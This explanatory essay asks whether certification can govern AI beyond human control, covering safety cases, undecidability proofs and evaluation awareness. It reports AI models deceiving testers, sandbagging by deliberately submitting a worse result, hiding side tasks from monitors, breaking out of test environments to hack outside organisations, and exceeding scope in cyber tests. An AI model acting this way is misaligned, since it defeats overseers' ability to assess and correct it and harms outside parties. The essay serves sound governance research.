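# Whether certification can govern AI beyond human control, and whether it can build trust between rival developers

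## What certification is and what it can tell outsiders

Certification lets people who cannot inspect a thing themselves rely on someone who has. It is routine for kitchen appliances, factories and organic farms, and since about 2020 governments and professional bodies have been building certification schemes for AI. AI raises the unusual question of what a certificate can do once the thing certified is more capable than the people certifying it.

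### Who does what

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, define certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria. They also briefly question whether anyone could usefully certify AI at or above human level.

Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and wants to sell it to hospitals. The model is the object of certification. The company is the applicant, because it controls the model and wants the certificate. A consulting firm, the assessor, examines the model against the criteria. A government agency, the certifier, reads the firm's findings and issues the certificate. The hospitals are the audience. One organisation can hold several of these roles. An agency with its own laboratory could both assess and certify. The company could also assess and certify its own model, which Cihon and colleagues call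 self-certification, but this carries an obvious conflict of interest.

The company also chooses what to have certified. It can submit the finished model (system certification) or the way it designs, trains, tests, secures and releases its models (process certification). It could even have its engineers certified, or itself as an organisation. A hospital learns quite different things from each. One common type of certificate covers an "AI management system", meaning the policies and routines by which a company runs its AI. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), such a certificate is evidence of how the company governs its systems, but somebody still has to examine a particular system to learn how it behaves.

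ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary of the two main international standards bodies, is stricter about who may certify. It reserves the word "certification" for third parties, who are independent of the supplier and have no interest as users in what is being assessed. A company that vouches for its own model makes a "declaration". A hospital that runs its own tests before buying is a second party, and the glossary has no special term for any statement it might issue. The looser usage is more convenient for AI, where developers do much of the testing themselves, but the stricter one helps outsiders distinguish a company's own claim that its model has passed from an independent finding.

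### Standards, audits, licences and accreditation

People often use "standard" as if it meant "certificate", but a standard is only a list of requirements, which anyone can write and any company can claim to follow. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes certification as the step that turns a framework into verified practice.

ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An audit can end in a report with no certificate, and a certificate can rest on something much weaker than an audit, such as a read-through of the application. A good deal of AI auditing is done without requirements set beforehand. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established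 standard or certification, and that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these exercises look more like evaluations than formal audits. That seems right, because a company can neither pass nor fail if nobody has set the requirements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise terms for this work. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. Assessment covers both. The paper recommends audits of frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest capability of the day. These audits would combine verification and evaluation, and would require deep access to non-public information.

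Unlike a licence, a certificate does not give an authority's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance it conveys is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee either. Lawmakers can make a certificate work like a licence by forbidding the sale of uncertified products, as the EU does with the CE mark on various goods. Where no such law exists, a company can sell its model to hospitals without a certificate, and if it had one and lost it, it would lose customers but not the right to trade.

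Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. In September 2025, the British government set out plans for the wider market. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, these begin with certifying individual professionals and leave the accreditation of firms for later. The value of accreditation depends on what the accrediting body checks. *The Quality of Audits* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2004) studied food certification and found that accreditation was largely a formality, with no supervision of the inspections themselves.

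### What outsiders cannot see

The company knows far more about its model than the hospitals do. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Because of it, the hospitals have trouble choosing a supplier and, later, telling whether that supplier is keeping its promises.

If buyers cannot tell a carefully made model from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and a company that spends money on it cannot earn that money back. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is now such a market. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

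Even careful AI companies have reasons not to publish everything. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites the standard result that suppliers generally reveal their quality when outsiders can verify it and disclosure costs nothing. AI meets neither condition. Suppliers can publicise favourable benchmark scores and under-report limitations, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that honestly documents its model's weaknesses also reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors. Some of the details ought to stay confidential anyway. The best argument for certification over plain transparency is that an assessor can examine the confidential details and give buyers such as hospitals only the verdict.

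How much outsiders need the assessor depends on the quality being assessed. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, sets out the usual classification. Buyers can judge clothes by looking at them before they pay, and wine by drinking it afterwards. Outsiders can establish credence attributes only through repeated observation or at great cost. Bias in the hospital model is an example. A single hospital can't conclude anything from a handful of odd recommendations, but a body that collects thousands of cases from many hospitals may see a pattern.

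Potemkin attributes, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, are those that outsiders cannot verify without inside information. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003), in *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* ("On the credibility of certification systems"), give organic farming, geographical origin and animal welfare as examples. A laboratory can detect pesticide residue, so a seller who lies about it runs a real risk of exposure, but an egg carries no trace of how the hen was treated, so a seller can lie about that with almost no risk. The only way to check such claims is to have someone observe production.

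The care that goes into developing an AI model is a quality of this second kind. Suppose two companies' models give the same answers to every question a hospital thinks to ask. One company spent months looking for dangerous advice and training it away. The other ran a few tests and left two bad results out of its report. The hospital cannot tell from the answers which company was more careful. Cihon and colleagues list the extent of a system's testing and its security among their Potemkin attributes, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a developer ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. The difference matters to the hospital because its questions cover a small part of what doctors will eventually ask, and the developer's diligence is some of the best evidence about the rest.

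Jahn and colleagues noticed that shoppers can hardly judge the inspection behind a food label, so for them the label is itself a Potemkin good. The hospitals have a similar problem. Instead of judging whether the company was careful, they now have to judge whether the assessor was.

### Two ways a certificate fails

The first failure is symbol-substance decoupling: the certifier attests that the object meets the criteria, and it does not. Cihon and colleagues give "ethics washing" as the AI example, in which a company proclaims ethical principles and does not enforce them in its products. In the hospital case, the agency might certify that the company tests every update for dangerous advice, on the strength of documents the company supplied, while the engineers had skipped the tests for the last two updates. (The reverse error, refusing a certificate to an object that deserves one, also counts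 as decoupling, but it worries people less.)

Food has a well-known case. A business in Germany stored organic grain in a warehouse contaminated with the pesticide nitrofen, and the certifier did not notice. Jahn and colleagues explain why certifiers may not look very hard. More thorough inspection costs a certifier the extra work (MC_I) and a higher chance that the client, who pays the bill, leaves for someone more lenient (MC_O). Slack inspection, if it comes out, costs reputation (MC_R) and legal liability (MC_L). All four are marginal costs, the cost of one more step up or down in thoroughness. A certifier that wants to minimise its costs settles where

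MC_I + MC_O = MC_R + MC_L

and has no reason to do better. The expected penalty for negligence is the probability of discovery, times the probability that the certifier is then liable, times the fine. Take some invented numbers: a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a one-in-five chance of liability and a fine of €1 million. The expected penalty is €20,000. If strictness would lose the certifier a client worth €50,000, the sums favour leniency. In most of the food schemes the study covered, discovery was unlikely and the threat of liability slight. The model assumes a certifier that cares only about money, which is unfair to many of them, but it does show which things a designer can change. Cihon and colleagues add two more remedies from the management literature: assess continuously instead of once, and make assessors gather their own evidence.

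None of this helps with means-ends decoupling, where the object meets every criterion but the certificate still does not achieve its purpose. This can happen without any cheating, because the criteria may be too simple or out of date. For example, a rule that developers must use a certain dataset because it represents patients well will hold them back once a better dataset appears.

AI certification has a version of this problem that food inspectors don't face, because a model can recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. If the model recognises the tests required for the hospital certificate, its behaviour in them is a weaker guide to its behaviour in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal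 states reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the readouts connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These are not failure rates, since the awareness may have changed very little of consequence. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering hardly any estimate of how much it changed, or in which direction. Until somebody measures that, hospitals will be unsure how much a pass tells them about the model's behaviour in use, even if the test was run and reported honestly.

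### Three ways AI could exceed human governance

Whether certification can govern an AI depends on whether people can still do three particular jobs, and AI could leave them unable to do one but still able to do the others. Calling an AI "more capable than the people certifying it" is too vague to settle this, because a chess program beats every official who might inspect it and poses no governance problem.

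Assessors might run every available test and still be unable to establish whether a model meets the criteria, because it is too complex, behaves differently under test, or produces work that nobody can check. Any certificate they issued would then be a guess. Parts of this problem already exist when the suspected party is human. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Systems can also become harder to assess over time. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that safety increasingly depends on auditing before release, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents, and maps how each could degrade.

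People might be unable to correct the system even if the assessment is perfect. The assessor finds that the model is dangerous and everyone believes the finding, but nobody can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. Cihon and colleagues had this case in mind. A certifier can always withdraw the certificate, but that has a practical effect only if someone can then act on the model itself, as a carmaker does with cars in a recall. People can lose this ability even when the model isn't superhumanly intelligent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may hold a copy, and no recall will reach every copy.

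Or people might be too slow, able to assess and correct the system only if they had more time. If an assessment takes three months and the company updates its model every month, each certificate describes a model that the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. Assessors also have trouble keeping up. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, lists accelerating AI capabilities and a shortage of skilled staff among the difficulties facing the country's assurance firms.

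These problems need different remedies. More or faster assessors would help people keep pace, but would not help with a system that nobody can switch off. A reliable off switch makes ignorance less dangerous, because people can stop a system they do not understand if they notice in time that they should.

By December 2026 developers were deploying AI agents on long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an example from AISI's own tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities, in which the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access,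 and it ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests, so people could still correct the arrangements around the model, at least in this case and after the incident.

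## The view that AI beyond human correction cannot be certified

The possibility that people might know an AI system is dangerous and still be unable to correct it led Cihon and colleagues to doubt, in 2021, that certification could reach the most advanced AI. They did not lay the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. A certificate governs an AI system only if someone can act on the finding behind it.
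2. People could be powerless to correct AI that matches or exceeds them in many domains.
3. So such AI might not be a viable object of certification.

The authors leave premise 1 implicit and give no argument for premise 2. The two works they cite in that sentence are surveys of experts on when AI would reach human level, not on whether people could still switch it off once it did. The authors also hedge throughout, writing that such AI "might not" be viable to certify, that people "could" be powerless, and that all this matters only to the extent that such AI is a significant concern. The passage is a single paragraph at the end of a section in which they warn that many people have tried and failed to predict AI.

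Later summaries gave this doubt even less weight. Seth Baum, summarising the paper by Cihon and colleagues for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, wrote that certifying advanced human-level AI could eventually become difficult. Jonas Schuett, summarising it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, left out the doubt and kept the more hopeful idea that certification could help govern how such AI is developed. The doubt was an aside, and it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out position. It still deserves a proper test, because a government that accepted it would have little reason to certify the most capable systems.

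Premise 1 is true only if "act" covers more than repair. A warning that a volcano is about to erupt is useful even though nobody can stop the eruption, because people can leave. Hospitals that learn a model is unsafe can disconnect it from their records even if its developer does not know how to fix it. This broader reading makes premise 2 much harder to satisfy, because people would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or avoid it.

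### Measurement is a separate problem

People often confuse this argument with the claim that nobody could establish whether a very capable system meets the criteria. A perfect test would refute that claim but would not resolve the worry about powerlessness.

Cihon and colleagues are less pessimistic about measurement, which they discuss in another part of their paper. They wrote in 2021 that methods for checking fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development, and concluded that certification schemes should update their criteria as the methods improved. Baum's summary may slightly blur the distinction between learning about a system and acting on it, since it refers to systems that "exceed the capacity of human governance", and governing involves both.

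Evaluation awareness is one good reason to worry about measurement, but it applies to current methods, which could get better or worse. A proof that measurement is impossible would be more final, and some researchers think mathematics provides one.

### What the theorems prove

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure is guaranteed to finish and give the right answer in every case.

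The proof about harm starts by supposing that a checker, Harm(R, D), could always determine correctly whether program R, given input D, would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could then write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and does something harmful if T ever finishes. The new program would harm people exactly when T finishes, so running the checker on it would reveal whether T finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

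Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It covers properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to "never recommends a fatal dose" but not to "has fewer than a thousand lines", which can be checked by counting. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to whether an AI's outputs always satisfy a given standard, and gives an intuitive version of the proof. If an infallible checker existed, a developer could build a model that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

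These proofs are sound, but they concern a checker that must answer correctly for every possible program. A certifier can instead refuse a certificate to any system whose safety it cannot determine, including the mischievous developer's. Alfonseca and colleagues define control as letting a program run if and only if it is harmless, so their controller must allow every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one. The theorem no longer applies if the controller may block some harmless programs. A certifier that refuses uncertain cases will turn away some safe systems. Many programming tools already do the same, rejecting some harmless programs because they cannot confirm that the programs are free of a certain kind of error.

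A problem that is undecidable in general can also be settled in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues provide an example. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and the "busy beaver" for a given number of states is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. When the paper came out, the record holder among five-state machines wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had determined whether about 40 other machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining machines in a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder was the busy beaver. But the five-state case took decades to settle, so the example is little comfort to anyone hoping to inspect a large AI model after the fact.

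A more promising approach is to build systems that people can check. Melo and colleagues point out that if engineers start with components proved safe, and combine them only in ways proved to preserve safety, every system they build will be safe too. They could build an unlimited number of different systems this way. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to methods that must work for arbitrary programs.

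An ordinary neural network that takes an input of fixed size and does a fixed amount of calculation always stops, so in principle an assessor could test it on every input. This is impossible in practice because an input of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10^2408 possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the judge, and nobody knows how to write a complete test for good medical advice.

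Even the guarantee that a system will stop is easy to lose. Developers increasingly run models as agents, calling the same model repeatedly until its output marks the task as complete. This loop may never end, and a judge that approved each output separately has not approved their combined effect. A fixed limit on the number of steps ensures that the system stops, which makes its properties decidable again, though not necessarily practical to check.

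Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs and rejected them. They acknowledge that engineers formally verify software for jobs such as train scheduling, but they argue that a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may well be right that an AI simple enough to verify would not be worth having, but this is a prediction about engineering, not a consequence of the theorem. They also note that people run billions of programs on their phones and computers without formal guarantees and are confident "for all practical purposes" that none will start a nuclear war. They concede that computability theory cannot determine whether the same practical safety would extend to superintelligence.

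Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that complete certainty about an AI's safety is impossible even in theory, as it is for mathematical proofs and all other software. Whoever or whatever checks the AI should also be checked, as should the second checker, and so on without end. The chain usually ends with a human being, whose workings nobody can verify. This is an argument from infinite regress, not a theorem about any particular system. It applies equally to lifts, aeroplanes and the accreditation bodies that check certifiers, and people certify those anyway. Yampolskiy concedes that more checking should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

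He also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less likely it is to be predictable, controllable or verifiable. If true, this would be far more troubling for certification than the regress, because assurance would keep getting harder as systems became more capable. But he argues for this by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and does not prove it. The recent evidence is mixed. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model that September, describes the model as harder to monitor than its predecessor. However, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

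### Withholding the system

None of this bears on premise 2, which is about power. Cihon and colleagues seem to have pictured people trying to control a system already operating in the world. An assessor can examine a system much earlier. If the law requires a certificate before release and the assessor finds a serious problem, the remedy is for the developer not to release the system, which doesn't require anyone to overpower it.

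This exposes a gap in the 2021 passage, which moves from the possibility that people could be powerless over such AI to the suggestion that certification may only have a role in its development, "while humans are still in command". There can be a period between development and any loss of control when the system is finished but exists only on its developer's computers. A certificate issued then concerns the system itself, and people can still act on it.

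How long that period lasts depends more on power than on capability, and a system can become more capable without becoming more powerful. A system's power depends on whether it can reach the internet, what permissions it has, who holds copies of it and how many people rely on it. By the autumn of 2026, models exceeded most people in several fields. GPT-6 Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also judged that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still decided when to release the model, and had delayed it for extra safety work.

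OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, and the model was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. OpenAI dropped the release even though it had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, according to a report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

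This was not certification, because OpenAI tested its own model against its own standard and no outside certifier had a say. But the infeasibility argument casts doubt on whether a finding can lead to an effective response, and here it did. The researchers found a problem, and the company withheld the model. This is only one case, and it was easy in an important respect, because the tests revealed the deception. If the model had hidden its deception, OpenAI would have had no reason to withhold it, although that would have been a failure of measurement rather than of OpenAI's power to respond.

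### When withholding fails

Holding back a release protects outsiders only if the system cannot reach them before release. The journalist Seetharaman reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Requiring a certificate for release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, was not involved. According to TechSpot, agents from several firms, including OpenAI, had hacked other organisations.

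OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident, the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. So people were still in control, though they acted too late to prevent the harm.

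The obvious answer is to put the checkpoint earlier, as OpenAI has begun to do. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A government could require a certificate at any of these points.

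An earlier checkpoint is safer, but it gives the assessor less to examine. Before training begins, the assessor can inspect only the plans, the security of the computers and the behaviour of smaller models, which is roughly the evidence OpenAI was gathering while its largest run was on hold. This evidence helps in deciding whether to proceed, but a certificate based on it would cover the developer's preparations, not the finished system. So for a system dangerous enough to escape during training, Cihon and colleagues would be right that certification can only govern development.

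Between those extremes, much depends on how fast people can react. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the work if they cannot. The whole process could take an hour, which is quick by the standards of any certification body but long enough for software that is good at breaking into computers to do a great deal.

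Withholding also fails if nobody is willing to accept the expense and delay. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. In its April 2025 safety framework, the company had already said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism at the time. Days before OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, its rival Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

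*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and its proposal for shared thresholds that every developer would have to meet before going further. Strictly, premise 2 is about powerless developers rather than unwilling ones. The result is the same for people relying on the certificate, since a dangerous system goes ahead in both cases. But the two cases need different remedies, because a law, a fine or an agreement with rivals can change a developer's mind but would not affect a system that had escaped everyone's control.

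The argument therefore holds under a narrower condition than originally stated: by the time anyone has a finding, nobody willing to act on it can still withhold the system, stop it or keep out of its reach. Greater capability makes this more likely but is neither sufficient nor necessary. A fairly modest model may meet the condition if copies are already on thousands of computers. A far more capable one does not meet it while it runs only on its developer's isolated machines, provided the isolation holds and the developer is willing to keep it there.

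## The view that the system itself can still be certified

A certificate is worth having if people can still withhold the system and the finding behind the certificate is sound. Those who think finished systems can still be certified would reach that finding by arguing from evidence, by mathematical proof, or by having other AI systems look for faults that people would miss. They also ask less of a certificate than sceptics often assume. It has to show only that a model is safe enough for a stated use, such as drafting prescriptions for a pharmacist to check, not that the model is safe in general.

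### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure could kill people or destroy property. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice has spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

A safety case has a claim at the top that could turn out to be false, evidence such as test results at the bottom, and an argument in between that explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones. Writing the argument down matters because evidence can be genuine but irrelevant to the claim. An assessor given a folder of good test results may not notice that none of the tests involved children. The gap is easier to spot if the claim explicitly covers "all patients".

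*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system cannot cause a given harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, and only this kind requires trusting the system.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft prescriptions, and worries that someone tampered with the training data so that the model quietly favours one company's drugs. The developer's top claim is that the model will not steer this hospital's adult patients towards a company's drugs for reasons unrelated to their care. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

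The developer of a fairly weak model can argue that the model is unable to slant its work without being caught. Testers tell the model to favour the company as subtly as it can, and reviewers spot the slant in 49 of 50 batches. If the model can't hide a slant when told to try, it probably can't hide one of its own.

Then the developer builds a more capable model, and reviewers catch only 20 batches in 50. The inability argument no longer holds, so the developer argues instead that the model can be trusted. In 10,000 test cases, its choices match those of independent specialists. This supports the claim only if the model would behave the same way with real patients. The developer might reply that the model cannot tell tests from real prescriptions, or could not keep up a pretence for 10,000 cases. But both replies are inability claims, which weaken as the model improves, so the trust argument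 depends on an inability argument too.

More testing cannot make up for doubt about whether the model was pretending. Suppose the case for certification needs three things to be true: the tests resemble real use, the model passed them, and it was not pretending. If an assessor is 95% confident of each, and they are independent, overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If confidence that the model was not pretending falls to 60%, the total falls to about 54%. Even certainty about the other two would only raise it to 60%.

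### What developers have published

In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* noted that frontier companies had yet to publish their first AI safety cases. Later that year, Anthropic published a pilot, which it titled a "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have reached a predetermined level of risk. A certifier would need such a level to decide whether a system passes.

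Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, comes closer to a full safety case. It assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might misuse its position inside a powerful organisation in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

The core of the argument is that Opus 4.6 does not have dangerous hidden goals. Anthropic argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce them, partly because people had used similar earlier models widely without seeing warning signs. It had also looked for such goals and found none. And it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such a search, which is the same step that weakened in the prescription example. (The report also relies on monitoring and security,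 which is a separate kind of argument.)

Some of the evidence for this last step is that the model got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, which suggests that it could not keep up a deception across thousands of monitored conversations. In a test called SHADE-Arena, testers told it to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic did not consider this strong evidence, since it had no human results for comparison. It also warned that its argument from earlier models could not show in advance that all future models would be safe.

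Two months later, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company judged that the model might be able to perform every task its harmful scenarios required, if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on most arguments that the model was unable to do these tasks, keeping only those about its ability to act secretly and reliably. It also gave less weight to the good record of earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger than before.

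Some evidence of inability remained, since neither Mythos Preview nor other recent models could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation with an AI investigator. But on SHADE-Arena, in runs with long written reasoning, the rate of undetected success rose from about zero to about 3.8%. In one transcript from another test, the model deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. A technical error had also exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward system in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic did not know whether the error had mattered much, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

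By August, the inability step came first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Much of the rest of the argument depends on the first claim, because a clean record is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden bad behavior. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

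### Can a certifier rely on a safety case?

One objection, based on these reports, is that inability arguments stop holding as models improve, so safety cases will fail just when people most need them. The reply is that a certifier can refuse a certificate when the developer cannot make the case, which is useful as long as somebody can withhold the system. The developer can also apply for a narrower use. A model that might be able to corrupt safety research if it ran a laboratory's computers may have no way to do so while drafting letters for a clinic. This is a good reply, but if the pattern in Anthropic's reports continues, the most capable models may be certifiable only for more modest uses than their developers want.

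*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. The paper proposes reusable templates that match types of claim with types of argument and evidence. Developers can keep updating them as a system changes. Specifying how a system will be used provides some of the missing boundary. A hospital, for example, can specify which records the model reads and who sees its output. The templates help less with failures that nobody has thought of.

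Developers may also persuade themselves that their systems are safe. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). It had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed, and thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a certifier deciding before release would not have.

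In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

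A certifier in METR's position should insist on certifying the developer's case for its conclusion, rather than the conclusion itself. Otherwise a developer could pass by reaching the right conclusion for bad reasons, and would learn nothing that helped it with the next model.

An outside review also depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it had the right to veto publication or redact any part, and a certifier that the applicant can silence is a weak one even if the applicant behaves well. METR expects different terms in future.

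### Proof in place of argument

Some researchers want something firmer than a persuasive case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

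Take an AI controller for an insulin pump. Its world model describes how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. Patients differ, so it contains a whole set W of possible patients. The specification might say that the probability of dangerously low blood sugar on any day must not exceed some small number ε. The verifier then has to establish that

P_w(dangerously low blood sugar) ≤ ε for every w in W

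The proof does not cover a patient who is not in W. If δ is the probability that a real patient falls outside W, the overall risk could be as high as roughly ε + δ. Suppose the proof gives an ε of one in a million, but the engineers think there is a one in a hundred chance that their model leaves a real patient out. The upper bound on the risk to that patient is then about 1%, and a better proof would barely lower it because almost all of it comes from doubt about the world model.

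Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model of the world only as detailed as the specification and the use require. An insulin pump, for example, needs a model of blood sugar but not of the economy. Where possible, the model should err on the side of caution by including more possible effects than will really occur.

But a world model can predict well and still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) traces how errors in a system's observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions, and how updates can preserve those errors. A blood-sugar model that is right 99.9% of the time may be wrong mainly about patients with kidney failure. One response is to measure the gap between model and reality. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that can also be formally analysed, and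 cites work in which researchers could measure how much error a simplified model introduced. The paper is mostly a research agenda. Another response is to keep checking the model in use. If a patient's readings stop fitting it, the pump can raise an alarm and switch to a simpler controller.

### What has become of the proposal

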